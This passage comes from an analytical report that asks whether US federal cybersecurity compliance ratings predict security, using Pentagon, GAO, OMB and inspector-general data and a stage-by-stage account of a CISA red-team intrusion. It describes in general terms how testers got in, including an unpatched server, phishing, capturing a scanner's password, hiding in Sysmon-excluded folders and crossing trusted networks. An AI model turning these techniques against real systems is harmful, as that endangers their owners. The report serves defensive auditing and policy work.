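| 2017 | 30 programs; 12 command campaigns | Better patching and configuration made entry harder | Find exploitable problems in almost every test |
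| 2018 | 38 programs; 54 command events | Red teams more often needed extra time | Endanger missions "too often" with low-skill techniques |
| 2023 | Nine commands and four services | Outer defenses effective at most of them | Generally succeed once inside |

The most specific evidence that patching helped comes from the earlier years. In 2014, red teams reported that some beginner and intermediate exploits failed more often than before. DOT&E attributed this to better compliance with policies such as installing patches on time, which stops exploits that rely on known flaws.

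DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2015 compares networks tested in the same year. Testers kept finding outdated patches and badly configured software on some networks. But networks with current patches and good configuration were noticeably harder to break into and lacked weaknesses that were routine elsewhere. Phishing worked less well on networks that disabled links in emails. On some networks, administrators allowed only approved programs to run, which kept the red team from expanding its foothold.

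In one exercise that year, defenses blocked the red team's path through the network. DOT&E brought in a group it had set up to lend more advanced techniques to ordinary red teams, and two developers supplied tools to get past the defenses. DOT&E said it did this because defenses had improved, publicly available exploits no longer worked, and intelligence agencies judged that the adversary in the scenario would have better tools. Stronger defenses had plainly made a successful attack harder here, although a well-equipped adversary could still carry one out.

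By 2016, some military programs and networks had for the first time defended themselves effectively against red teams imitating attackers with limited capabilities. Networks could "usually" withstand such attacks when patches were current and configurations met the standard. This is the strongest statement in favor of compliance in these reports, because it links how well a network was maintained to the result of an attack. But red teams portraying a moderate attacker "or below" still routinely got into networks and worked there undetected for long periods.

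Testers described the same change in DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2017. They consistently said that better patching and configuration made networks harder to penetrate, and defenders were detecting red teams more often than in 2014. Yet almost every assessment and test still found exploitable problems, many of them unpatched or badly configured devices.

### What happened after the red team got in

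The gains were mostly at the edge of the network. Once inside, red teams often used stolen logins and administrative tools that were already installed. Patching does not remove either, because both are legitimate parts of a network. In 2016, defenders had no sensors that could distinguish an intruder with a valid login from the employee who owned it. They had to look for unusual behavior instead, and few had the tools to do that.

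The 2017 results support this explanation. Defenders detected red teams much more often when the teams had to bring in unauthorized software than when they could use the network's own tools. Limiting who may use administrative tools can therefore make attackers easier to detect even if it doesn't keep them out, which is a reason to consider detection when choosing controls.

In the 2014 exercise Turbo Challenge, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, quickly detected a red team imitating an intermediate attacker and stopped it from affecting any mission. DOT&E called this one of the few times that a command had thwarted an attacker at that level. The command enforced strong passwords and had secured its outward-facing servers, both of which a compliance assessor could check. But its staff also consistently reviewed network logs with automated scripts and responded well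 to what they found.

New security equipment did not make up for a lack of skill. The Army and Air Force began installing the Joint Regional Security Stacks, room-sized suites of equipment meant to standardize network defense, without the independent cybersecurity assessments that major programs normally need. A later assessment found key deficiencies in the technology, the procedures and the training. The equipment created new problems for defenders who already had trouble with their old networks, even though installing it can make an agency look better protected on paper.

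DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2023 describes effective outer defenses at most of the commands and services assessed. Several commands had become better at detecting and responding to attacks, and defenders stopped more of them before the red team reached its objective. But defenses against intruders already inside were often lacking, and red teams that got in generally succeeded. DOT&E considered a persistent adversary highly likely to get through any outer defense, given enough time. Pentagon policy had by then moved towards "zero trust" designs, which assume an intruder is already inside. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2022 report that years of its own work supported that assumption.

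In fiscal 2023, some relatively simple attacks delivered malicious code by radio instead of through the ordinary network, and they caused critical disruptions to missions. A command that had patched every office computer could still have been vulnerable to them.

### Weapons whose builders thought they were secure

Weapons did worse than office networks. DOT&E found significant vulnerabilities in nearly every new system tested for cybersecurity in fiscal 2014. Novice or intermediate techniques were enough to find nearly all of them, and testers never needed advanced ones. Program managers had worked to fix the flaws found in earlier years, but the new tests revealed others.

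The office revised its test procedure that August to have two phases. Testers first work with the program's managers to find weaknesses, and the managers get a chance to fix them. In the second phase, a red team attacks while a military unit uses the system, and the testers judge whether the unit can still carry out its mission. Some programs in 2014 had left too little time for the first phase and the repairs, so their second-phase results partly reflect bad planning, though an enemy would also have benefited from the unrepaired flaws.

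GAO came to similar conclusions in 2018 after reviewing reports on selected weapons tested between 2012 and 2017. Testers routinely found vulnerabilities that could affect a weapon's mission. They took control of systems with relatively simple tools and went largely undetected, in part because of poorly managed passwords and unencrypted communications. GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, since the Pentagon had not tested every program and the tests did not cover the full range of threats.

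The auditors also interviewed officials from nine major weapons programs, who believed their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. The auditors chose the nine programs deliberately, so the interviews don't show how common this attitude was. Still, *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity*, by GAO assistant director Chitikila (2019), lists "discounting results" and "pointing to controls" among the challenges the Pentagon had to overcome.

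The most important misuse of compliance evidence here is citing a system's security controls to dispute a test in which testers took over the system. The test has already shown that those controls failed in combination. An official might reasonably object that the testers had access no real enemy would get, or that a flaw has since been fixed. Both objections concern the test itself and can be checked. GAO itself cautioned that weaknesses found during development may be gone by the time a weapon enters service.

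However, many of the weapons systems may have failed because their builders faced few security requirements, which makes the results weaker evidence against compliance. GAO found that the Pentagon had long concentrated on securing its networks and, until recently, had not made cybersecurity a priority when it bought weapons. The networks are a fairer test of compliance because their owners had been under pressure to comply for years.

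### Other reasons why attacks got harder

The network results suggest that compliance increases the skill and time an attack requires but does not stop a capable attacker. However, several other things changed over the same period, and some of them could explain part of this pattern.

One explanation is that the red teams were overworked. The private sector hired away many of their most experienced members while demand for tests grew. In 2016 DOT&E warned that the remaining testers had too little training time to keep up with advanced attackers. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2018 describes the best teams as overscheduled and overwhelmed, and in several cases no team was available. An overworked team may need longer to break into a network even if the network is no more secure than before.

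In 2018, the Army red team ran more than 200 events and met or exceeded its objectives in most of them, but it needed extra time increasingly often. DOT&E attributed this partly to better defenses and partly to too little time to prepare the attacks. It did not say how much each contributed, so the delays alone are weak evidence that compliance made systems harder to break into.

The shortage of testers is a poor explanation for the 2015 results. Testers that year found up-to-date networks harder to enter than others, and a general decline in skill would have made both harder to enter. The shortage also doesn't explain why public exploits stopped working on networks whose defenses had improved. It does make the testers' continued success against compliant networks more worrying. If tired teams with mostly ordinary tools could keep getting in, a rested team from a foreign intelligence service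 would presumably do better.

Differences in defender staffing are harder to rule out. The successful defenses DOT&E had seen by 2017 were in small networks, such as those at command headquarters, which typically had at least one defender for every few hundred user accounts. Red teams found it easy to hide in large networks like the Air Force's, which had roughly 800,000 users. Small, well-staffed networks are probably also better patched, so some of the apparent benefit of patching may come from having enough people who know the network. DOT&E did not publish figures that would separate the two effects.

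The tests were also getting harder, which would hide some of the improvement. If testers get more time and better tools as defenses improve, their success rate can stay high even as the networks become considerably harder to attack. Commanders allowed increasingly realistic attacks, although they still seldom permitted the full disruption that an enemy might cause. From 2015, DOT&E also ran longer campaigns in which red teams could study a network outside the usual short exercise. By 2016, these campaigns had found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of shorter exercises had missed. In fiscal 2023, one campaign lasted about six months and involved three teams.

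Finally, some of the improvement came from the tests rather than from routine compliance work, though it may look like better compliance. DOT&E's assessors told commands what they had found, helped with repairs, and came back to verify them. At one major command in 2018, leaders made the repairs a top priority, and within 60 days staff had fixed every vulnerability that an assessment had identified.

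The effect appeared as early as fiscal 2004, when DITSCAP was still in force. That year, DOT&E's assessors ran friendly vulnerability checks, helped with repairs, and then carried out red-team attacks. DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises* reports that every team, friendly or hostile, found vulnerabilities, most of them basic. Commands that agreed to the full sequence could withstand more skilled attackers than those that agreed to only part of it. DOT&E attributed this largely to preparation, since a command that expects an attack has a reason to get its network ready. But commands chose how much testing to accept, and the more confident ones may have volunteered for the full sequence.

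The best-supported conclusion is that patches and correct settings removed known ways in, forcing attackers to find better tools or steal a login. It is impossible to say how much harder an accredited system was to break into than an unaccredited one, because systems needed accreditation to operate normally and the published tests include no unaccredited comparison group.

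## Does a better rating predict better security?

The Pentagon's tests suggest that good patching and configuration make a network somewhat harder to attack, but they don't show whether agencies with high ratings are generally safer than those with low ratings. Nobody appears to have published a study that correlates FISMA ratings with break-ins or test results agency by agency, though OMB has published some of the figures it would need. Researchers have also examined other security standards. The evidence suggests that ratings partly reflect how well an agency manages its security but are a poor guide to whether it would stop or even notice a capable attacker.

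### Incident response on paper and in tests

In fiscal 2011, inspectors general (IGs) found compliant programs for incident response and reporting at 16 of the 24 large agencies. This tied with security budgeting for the highest count of any area. But OMB's *Fiscal Year 2011 Report to Congress* also shows that, on average, an agency's security operations center, the team that watches its network for intruders, detected 49 percent of the activity of the agency's own penetration testers. This was the lowest figure among the 15 capabilities in the report's summary table. The highest was 99 percent, for the security training of ordinary users.

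The average hides a sharp split. OMB's chart shows 20 agencies. Nine detected at least 83 percent of the activity, three detected between 32 and 59 percent, and eight detected nothing. The 20 figures add up to 983, so the average is

983 / 20 ≈ 49 percent with the zeros, or

983 / 12 ≈ 82 percent without them.

OMB did not explain the zeros. The simplest explanation is that eight operations centers missed every test, much as the Social Security Administration (SSA) failed to detect its auditors. But OMB mentions that several agencies detected incidents through "other business processes", and an operations center would get no credit if, for example, someone on the help desk raised the alarm. Some agencies may have run very few tests, and an agency that counted a single event could report only 0 or 100 percent. Others may have misunderstood the question. The zeros probably don't represent agencies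 that ran no tests, because four of the 24 large agencies are missing from the chart.

Agencies may have misunderstood the question, since that had happened the year before. The average for 2010 was 70 percent, and OMB describes the change to 49 percent as a drop. But the government reworded the question after the earlier mistakes, so comparing the two figures can't establish that agencies got worse at detecting intruders.

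The split remained in fiscal 2012, when the average was 63 percent. By the figures in the White House report for that year, about ten of the 22 agencies detected nearly everything, which means that the other twelve averaged only about a third:

(22 × 63 − 10 × 99) / 12 = 33 percent.

The 2011 figures don't show whether agencies with compliant incident response programs detected more attacks, because OMB did not compare the two results agency by agency. Two-thirds of agencies had compliant programs, and the average center missed half of the attacks. Eight agencies lacked a compliant program, and eight reported detecting nothing. If they were the same eight, the IGs' verdicts would have predicted detection very well. The match wasn't perfect, since SSA's IG found its program compliant in the same year that its staff failed to notice a takeover of the network, but one agency can't show how common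 that was.

Most of the IGs' questions were also not about detection. The most common incident response problem they found was an incomplete policy, at 8 of 23 agencies. Seven agencies had failed to report incidents to law enforcement as required, and six lacked the technology to connect related events. Only the last of these problems has much to do with noticing an intruder. An agency could have excellent procedures for handling the intrusions it detects and still be poor at detecting them.

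The current maturity scale handles this better because it grades detection and response separately. The IGs' council reviewed ratings from fiscal 2020 to 2023. According to a summary in MeriTalk, a trade publication, the IGs consistently rated incident response and security training higher than other areas, while detection was the weakest function at large agencies in 2022. The separate grades at least show that an agency may be good at responding to intruders but bad at finding them.

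### How stable the scores were

A score that changes mostly at random from year to year can't predict much, including break-ins. In the compliance scores OMB published for fiscal 2010, 2011 and 2012, some agencies kept almost the same score, while others moved from one end of the scale to the other.

| Agency | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | 100 | 96.9 | 98 |
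| USAID | 90.4 | 53.8 | 66 |
| NASA | 60.8 | 92.9 | 92 |
| Veterans Affairs | 57.0 | 52.8 | 81 |
| Interior | 24.6 | 42.2 | 92 |
| Agriculture | 13.7 | 32.5 | 34 |

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. OMB did not publish any correlations, but they can be calculated from its tables for the 23 agencies with scores. The correlation is 0.76 between the 2010 and 2011 scores, 0.67 between 2011 and 2012, and only 0.47 between 2010 and 2012. The square of 0.47 is about 0.22, so an agency's 2010 score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in 2012 scores.

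With so few agencies, removing one can change the result a lot. The two-year correlation rises to 0.61 without Interior and falls to 0.30 without Agriculture, which came last every year.

Changes to the scoring explain some of the movement. OMB had already adjusted the formula for 2011. For 2012, the number of attributes fell from 127 to 96, and IGs reported whether a program was in place instead of choosing among three verdicts. The number of agencies with all eleven areas in order rose from three to twelve in one year. These changes may explain part of Interior's 50-point jump. So the correlations probably understate how stable the agencies' programs were.

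An agency's score probably helped predict its score the following year, but not much the year after that. High scores lasted somewhat better than the average suggests, as four of the six agencies that scored at least 90 in 2010 did so again in 2012. But a steady score can still fail to reflect security weaknesses. SSA's score was among the steadiest, even though its auditors broke into its systems more than once.

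### Whether agencies' own figures are reliable

The IGs' scores at least came from outside agency management. Agencies reported their own detection rates and most of the other security figures in OMB's reports, and there have been few public checks of such figures.

For 2010 and 2011, OMB had agencies' own reports on their use of DNSSEC as well as an automated scan of government domains, and the two gave "very different results". DNSSEC is a system of digital signatures that helps stop attackers from redirecting visitors to a fake version of a website. The 2012 report notes the same problem and attributes many failures to expired certificates. An agency could therefore report in good faith that it had the safeguard when it no longer worked.

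*The Social Security Administration's Reporting Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2021) reports a much more detailed check. Agencies had to answer 87 questions for the end of fiscal 2019, and the auditors asked SSA for evidence behind 45 of its answers. SSA could support 14 of them, had not kept adequate evidence for 12, and had answered the other 19 incorrectly.

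Several mistakes concerned how much equipment SSA had and how much of it was under control:

- SSA reported 26 systems with a current authorization to operate. It had left out its cloud systems and some smaller ones, and had included three whose authorization had expired. The next quarter it reported 54.
- It reported 8 cloud providers and 12 cloud services, while its own inventory listed 10 providers and 21 services.
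- It reported checking all 273,144 devices on its network for vulnerabilities. SSA had habitually entered its total number of devices as the number checked, and the total was wrong too, because it included mobile phones and similar devices that belonged elsewhere.
- It gave wrong figures for the serious software flaws left unrepaired on its most important systems, which is one of the things an attacker would most like to know.

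The auditors chose the 45 answers by looking for metrics with known problems and answers they could easily verify, rather than at random, so the sample's 42 percent error rate doesn't apply to all 87. But at least 22 percent of the 87 were wrong, because the sample alone had 19 wrong answers.

Some of the errors made SSA look worse or smaller than it was, so poor record-keeping explains them better than deception does. SSA's own review was also badly suited to catching them. Staff asked for an explanation if a figure had risen by at least 10 percent or fallen by at least 5 percent since the previous quarter, so a figure that was wrong by a similar amount every quarter would pass. By February 2021 SSA had started to save dated evidence for its answers, and the IG made no recommendations.

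This was one agency in one year, and others may keep better records. Still, a researcher correlating self-reported security with break-ins would need to check the reports first, because random errors in them would make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

### What the questions measure

Even accurate answers are of limited use in predicting security if the questions cover only whether controls exist. GAO's *Federal Information Security* (2013) distinguishes compliance measures, which record whether a required control is in place, from effectiveness measures, which record how well the control works. GAO found that many of the questions inspectors general answered for fiscal 2012 let them report whether a program existed but not how well it worked.

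GAO compared some of the IGs' answers with audits of the same agencies from the same year. One IG reported that its agency's program to fix known weaknesses was effective and timely, but the IG's own audit found 4,377 unfixed weaknesses. Another IG reported that its agency updated its inventory of contractors' systems every year, but the agency gave GAO three inventories of its systems, and no two matched. A third reported that software scanning was fully in place, although its evaluation showed that the agency was not fully scanning any of the systems under review.

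GAO also found that in fiscal 2012, 23 of the 24 large agencies had weaknesses in their access controls, which restrict access to computer systems or detect unauthorized access. Eight agencies had compliance scores of 90 percent or more that year, so at least seven of them had such weaknesses. The weaknesses surely varied in severity, but a high score did not mean that an agency had fixed them.

The complaint has persisted even though the questions have changed since then. When GAO surveyed the large agencies for its 2024 report, 12 of 24 chief information officer (CIO) offices and 10 of 23 IGs thought the FISMA metrics did not always accurately evaluate an agency's security program. The IGs' doubts are more telling because they do the grading, while CIOs might be expected to criticize a test that most of their agencies fail. Fifteen CIO offices and nine IGs wanted the metrics to focus more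 on risk and less on compliance.

One agency gave GAO an example of how a correct answer can mislead. Suppose an agency has ten systems. Nine consist of a single server each, and all nine encrypt their stored data. The tenth has 100,000 devices holding sensitive data, and none of them encrypt it. The agency can truthfully report that 90 percent of its systems encrypt stored data, while the share of devices that do so is

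9 / 100,009 ≈ 0.009 percent.

OMB replied that it needs the metrics to track progress on the administration's priorities, and that it couldn't do this if it substantially changed all of them every year. The scores from 2010 to 2012 show why that concern is reasonable. But asking the same questions every year only helps if they are useful questions, and OMB could keep the existing ones while adding a few that test whether controls work.

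### Ratings and reported incidents

OMB has claimed that incidents fall as agencies' security programs improve. According to its *FISMA FY 2019 Annual Report to Congress* (2020), agencies reported 28,581 incidents in fiscal 2019, down 8 percent from 31,107 the year before. OMB wrote that the decline "is correlated with the continued maturation" of agencies' programs, and pointed to its own favorable "managing risk" ratings.

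This is weak evidence. OMB compared national totals from one year to the next, and many things other than the ratings could have changed the number of incidents. The decline also didn't last. GAO's figures show 30,819 incidents in 2020 and 32,543 in 2021, which was more than in 2018. OMB also built the "managing risk" ratings from agencies' answers to the chief information officers' questionnaire, and SSA's answers for the same year were unreliable.

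Incident counts are a poor measure of security. An agency that gets better at detecting intruders will report more of them, so its security can appear to worsen when it has improved. An agency can also report no incidents because it failed to detect them. *FISMA Grades*, an archived page about the marks the House of Representatives once gave agencies, notes that some agencies were reporting few incidents or none. The counts also include many events unrelated to hacking. In fiscal 2012, large agencies mostly reported lost or stolen equipment and mishandled sensitive information, some of it on paper.

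The closest thing to a proper statistical study of federal agencies looked at spending instead of ratings. FedScoop's *Legacy IT makes federal agencies less secure, study says* describes work by two business-school academics, one at Temple University and one at the University of Texas at Austin. They estimated that an agency could expect 5 percent fewer security incidents for every 1 percent of its spending that it moved from maintaining old systems to buying new ones. Agencies that moved old systems to the cloud or had strict data governance policies also had fewer incidents.

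The result is plausible, since vendors often stop supplying patches for old software. But the study was observational, and an agency with the money and competence to replace its systems may be better at security in other ways. Its outcome measure was also the same imperfect count of incidents. The 5 percent figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of the effect an agency would get by changing its budget.

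### Experiments on other security standards

Researchers have examined standards outside FISMA more directly, and they separate two problems that a federal rating mixes together. An assessor may certify an organization that breaks the rules, and an organization that follows every rule may still be insecure.

The payment card industry offers a good test of the assessors. Businesses that accept cards have to follow the industry's data security standard, and many pay an approved company to scan their websites for violations. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), by Rahaman and colleagues, describes BuggyCart, an online shop that the researchers built with security flaws of their choice so that they could see which ones each scanner missed.

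The researchers tested six payment-card scanning services, priced from $250 to $2,995 a year, and found what they called an alarming gap between the standard and its enforcement. They also tested four general-purpose web scanners to see whether these would catch the flaws the payment-card scanners had missed.

The researchers then ran lightweight tests on real online shops. They found at least one violation of the standard at 94 percent of the shops, and violations serious enough that the shop should have failed at 86 percent. These figures measure non-compliance, not how many shops criminals had broken into. But they show how a certificate can fail to predict security even if the standard behind it is good. If scanners pass shops that break the rules, a comparison of certified and uncertified shops will mostly measure how well the scanners work.

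For *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), six researchers read three US digital security standards line by line, looking for what could still go wrong at an organization that complied perfectly. They identified 148 problems of varying severity. Experts at organizations that use the standards assessed 49 of these, confirmed that 36 existed in their own environments, and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

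The experts reviewed only a third of the problems, so the confirmation rate of 36 in 49, or 73 percent, may not apply to the rest. The researchers also assumed that organizations use a standard literally as a checklist, although the compliance experts they consulted said this was common. The study shows that full compliance can leave real weaknesses. It does not show that compliance is useless, because the researchers did not compare compliant organizations with non-compliant ones, which may well have had all of these problems and more.

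Stevens and colleagues also found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard to the body that maintains it. A software company can usually patch a flaw once someone reports it, but a flaw in a standard may remain until the next revision. In the meantime, every organization that follows the standard literally will have the same flaw.

Many organizations know about such gaps and add protections beyond what the standard requires. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) studied this practice in sectors such as electricity, healthcare and finance. These additions make it harder to measure what compliance achieves. If the organizations that take compliance seriously also add the most protections, a simple comparison will attribute the benefits of that extra work to the standard.

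### Which controls have measured value

Patching and secure configuration have the best support in the federal record, but that support comes from Pentagon red teams' observations, without figures for the size of the effect. Replacing old systems has some statistical support from the study of agency spending, though that study has the problems described above. For most other things FISMA ratings cover, such as written policies, governance and training rates, no federal figures show how much protection they provide.

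Controls that stop few attacks on their own can still be useful. An accurate inventory probably helps, for example, because an agency can't patch a server it has forgotten it owns. Some controls, including security training and accreditation, are also hard to evaluate because they are nearly universal. In fiscal 2011, agencies reported giving annual security training to 99 percent of their users, which left almost no untrained users for comparison.

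Insurers could in principle do better, because they ask customers about individual controls and later see which customers make claims. But customers usually answer the questions themselves, and after SSA's experience it would be sensible to check a sample of the answers before relying on the results.

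## Why do the two kinds of assessment disagree?

An agency can deserve a good rating and still be successfully attacked. The rating summarizes how well the agency manages a long list of safeguards, while the attack shows that there is at least one way past them. Audits can easily miss such a route for several reasons. Many of the examples here come from one SILENTSHIELD assessment, the name the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives its long, unannounced tests. In this one, a CISA red team broke into a large civilian agency in 2023 and went undetected for five months. CISA's advisory on the exercise, AA24-193A, is detailed enough to compare with the questions that inspectors general (IGs) answer.

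### Averages hide the weakest point

Patches follow the same arithmetic as the passwords on a military network. Suppose an agency has 2,000 machines, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of being correctly patched. The chance that at least one lacks a patch is

1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86,

or about 86 percent. On average only two machines would be unpatched, so the agency could truthfully report near-perfect compliance. An attacker who scans the whole network needs to find only one of them.

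This again assumes that each machine fails independently, which is rarely true. If the machines received patches in 100 groups of 20, and each group succeeded or failed together, the average number of unpatched machines would still be two. But the chance of any failure would drop to

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.10,

although a failure would then leave 20 machines open at once. The attacker must also be able to reach the unpatched machine and exploit the flaw. The 86 percent is therefore the chance that an opening exists, and the chance of a break-in is lower.

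Maturity ratings can hide a weak point in the same way. If an IG simply averaged all 25 metrics, an agency could have one metric at Level 1, three at Level 5 and the other 21 at Level 4, and still reach the threshold for an effective program:

(1 + 3 × 5 + 21 × 4) / 25 = 4.0.

Under the current rules, IGs keep core and supplemental metrics apart, so this example needs adjusting. It works within a single function. Protect, which includes patching and logins, has eight core metrics, and they could average

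(1 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 4) / 8 = 4.0

with patching at Level 1. (An evaluator who first averaged the subject areas within Protect could get a slightly different figure.)

The overall figure can hide even more. In the evaluation of the small Gulf Coast council, Treasury OIG's contractor calculated the overall core score as the average of the six functions' scores. By that method, an agency with every core metric at Level 4 except patching, at Level 1, would score 3.625 for Protect and

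(5 × 4 + 3.625) / 6 ≈ 3.94

overall. The govern function has only one core metric, on the security of suppliers. If that metric were at Level 1 instead, the overall score would be 3.5. A failure in supplier management therefore lowers the score eight times as much as a failure in patching, simply because the two functions contain different numbers of questions.

An IG can correct for an average that hides a weak point. OMB's guidance, which CISA publishes, requires a written comment on every metric below Level 4, and the IG may call a program ineffective whatever its average. The weak point is therefore hidden mainly from people who see only the rating. Levels can vary widely within one agency. In fiscal 2025 the Small Business Administration's incident response earned the top level, "optimized", according to FedScoop, although every other subject area fell below the baseline.

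### Auditors sample, while attackers search

A large department has too many systems for an auditor to examine every one. Ernst & Young's fiscal 2025 audit of the Department of Health and Human Services included systems from five of its divisions, according to HHS OIG.

Auditors who sample systems usually find common weaknesses but often miss rare ones. Suppose an agency has 200 systems, and an auditor picks ten at random. The auditor will miss a weakness about 10 percent of the time if 40 systems share it, but 95 percent of the time if only one system has it. Auditors can improve on this by choosing the riskiest systems, if they know which those are.

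The SILENTSHIELD team didn't have to choose a sample. From one employee's workstation, it copied hundreds of megabytes of information about the network's accounts and machines that ordinary users could read. It then searched many file servers until it found a file of passwords that a former employee had left in an open folder. An audit sample would probably have missed that file, which might have been the only one of its kind at the agency.

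### A control can exist without working

The agency in the SILENTSHIELD test had endpoint detection software, which watches individual computers for signs of an attack. It quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the program they had sent by phishing email. But the defenders' daily routine did not always include reading its alerts.

The agency also used Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that logs activity on Windows machines, but stored the logging rules where any user could read them. The testers read the rules, saw which folders the rules excluded, and put their own software in those folders.

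The current metrics do cover performance. To reach Level 3 on the metric that includes endpoint detection, an agency must use the software consistently. For Level 4, it must also measure how well its defenses work and run exercises in which someone tries to take data out. These are good requirements, but they still depend on how the auditor checks them. An agency can prove that the software is installed even if nobody looks at its alerts. An auditor might discover this by picking ten old alerts and asking what the staff did about each.

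### Assessments stop at a boundary

Agencies authorize computer systems one at a time, and each IG evaluates a single agency. But networks often trust each other across these boundaries, so a user of one can log in to another. The IG metric on inventories measures whether an agency keeps an accurate list of its systems and their connections. An agency can do that without knowing anything about the passwords on the networks it connects to.

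CISA writes that regular assessments and audits rarely identify or test attack paths between organizations. It attributes this to network ownership, legal agreements and the difficulty of seeing inside vendors' systems. In 2023, its own red team followed such a path to a machine at another federal organization.

### Officials may accept a known weakness

An official who authorizes a system formally accepts its remaining risks. Under the metric on secure configuration, agencies should also have a "deviation process" for approving exceptions to the standard settings. In its guidance, OMB tells IGs to consider the agency's risk tolerance and any compensating controls (safeguards that make up for a missing one).

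Approving exceptions is sensible, because an agency can't fix everything and some fixes would break software it needs. But once an official approves an exception, the agency complies on paper while attackers can still use the weakness. Officials can also be wrong that another safeguard compensates for it, as auditors found at the Social Security Administration in 2012.

CISA's advisory shows the danger of judging weaknesses one by one. Its team gained administrator rights on many of the agency's servers by combining two weaknesses that might each seem minor: an old backup file that any user could read and a weak password on a long-unused account. The file contained an encrypted copy of the password. The advisory doesn't indicate that anyone had formally accepted the weaknesses the team used.

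### Ratings age

The Gulf Coast council's latest evaluation covers the year to March 2026 and came out in August. Evaluations of larger bodies take longer to appear. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) covers fiscal 2025 and came out on July 14, 2026, almost a year after IGs had to submit their answers. The Pentagon's inspector general announced its fiscal 2025 review in December 2024 and published an advisory on it more than 19 months later, according to DoW OIG. Managers usually hear about findings before publication, so the delay mostly misleads outsiders.

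The evidence behind a rating can be out of date. At the Office of Personnel Management, OPM OIG (2025) found that annual tests were overdue on six systems, including two that the government classes as high value assets.

The danger from a flaw can change within days, too quickly for an annual rating to reflect. About two weeks after the SILENTSHIELD team got in through an unpatched server, someone added code for exploiting the same flaw to a popular hacking toolkit. This made an attack that had required some skill much easier.

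### People work toward the score

Staff pay attention to what evaluators measure. To reach Level 3 on the hardware inventory metric, an agency must make sufficient progress toward reporting at least 80 percent of its government-issued equipment through a federal monitoring program. A manager with a deadline will naturally start with the standard laptops that are easiest to connect. Even if nobody cheats, the remaining 20 percent is then likely to include old and unusual machines, which are often the hardest to secure.

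The clearest documented case involves practice attacks rather than audits. Through practice, the defenders in the SILENTSHIELD test had become good at detecting their own agency's red teams, which relied on particular techniques. CISA's team used different ones and avoided nearly all of the defenders' detection rules. When the defenders found one of its programs, they wrote a rule that caught several similar programs but none from the team's other six toolkits.

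### The SILENTSHIELD test, stage by stage

CISA may test civilian agencies with or without notice. It spent about five months of 2023 imitating a foreign state's hackers against one agency, then about three months helping that agency's defenders improve. CISA's *FY 2023* (2023), the guidance for that year's evaluations, set a July 31 deadline for inspectors general to submit their answers. The agency's evaluators were therefore probably grading its security while the red team was attacking it.

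The team got in by two routes. The first was a web server in a part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system for large servers. The server had a known flaw that let outsiders run commands without logging in, and the agency had left it unpatched for three months. The team promptly reported the flaw to its few contacts at the agency, who knew about the test, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch. The second route was a phishing email to an employee who regularly dealt with the public.

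The team took over the Solaris servers partly through the agency's own security equipment. A vulnerability scanner regularly logged in to each server and ran a command with administrator rights. A mistake in how the scanner called this command let the team substitute their own program and capture the scanner's password, which gave them full control of every server in that part of the network.

On the Windows side, the former employee's file contained passwords for two powerful accounts. Nobody had changed either password in more than eight years, and the agency had not enrolled the accounts in its identity management system, which controls logins. The team used the accounts to reach a server where administrators worked. When a domain administrator logged in, the team took over the session and copied the credentials for the entire domain. The team could reach several of the agency's most sensitive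 servers, and the ones it entered had no noticeable extra protection.

The agency's Windows network trusted the networks of several other federal organizations. In the first organization's network, the team cracked a weak password, but the account had too few privileges for the team to go further. That organization's network trusted a second one, where the team cracked the password of a highly privileged account and gained access to a machine.

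All this time, the agency's security operations center did not appear to be investigating the team's activity. When one of the testers' programs malfunctioned and sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, the monitoring tools did not flag it as unusual. Some system administrators noticed strange behavior and investigated for weeks but did not tell the operations center. The testers saw them searching and reinstalled their software elsewhere. After five months, the team told the operations center about the attack.

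CISA did not name the agency, so its grades are unknown. For each stage, the table lists the closest IG metric and what an auditor would probably have recorded. Each metric's fiscal 2025 number comes first, with its earlier number in brackets.

| Stage | Closest metric | Probable audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Entry through the unpatched server | 15 (21), patching | A late patch, if the auditor looked at that server |
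| Entry by phishing | 22 (37), network defenses; 24 (42), training | Filters, endpoint software and training in place |
| Spread through Solaris | 19 (32), privileged accounts; 15 (21), scanning | Perhaps an unused account; regular scanning, as a strength |
| Spread through Windows | 18 (31), administrators' logins; 19 (32), privileged accounts | Old passwords and accounts missing from the identity system |
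| Crossing to other organizations | 7 (1), inventory and connections | Whether the agency had listed the connection |
| Five months undetected | 30 (54), detection; 31 (55), incident handling | Gaps in logging; a completed incident report |

### What an audit could have caught

An auditor could have found several of these failures with simple checks. Under the patching metric, agencies should patch critical flaws within 30 days, and comparing scan results with patch dates would have shown that this server was late. Comparing the privileged accounts with those in the identity system would have exposed the two accounts with old passwords. CISA also found that the agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, had no apparent process for approving or tracking installed software, and had several misconfigured or disabled firewalls. The IG metrics cover all of these subjects. Some of the gap between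 ratings and red-team results therefore comes from shallow auditing, and more thorough audits could close that part.

Other failures would have been very hard to find without an attack. A specialist might have spotted the scanner's error by reading its configuration closely, but most auditors would have counted regular scanning in the agency's favor. The path to the second outside organization depended on weak passwords at two other bodies that the agency's IG does not evaluate. A private tester working for one agency would probably also have had to stop at that agency's boundary, but CISA could continue because its authority covers civilian agencies generally.

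Incident handling is the best example of something testers can judge better than auditors. The agency's forensics team wrote a report on the initial break-in to the Solaris servers that described how the intruders got in but did not adequately cover how they spread and kept their access. An auditor would have seen a finished report and had little reason to doubt it. The testers knew what was missing because they had carried out the break-in.

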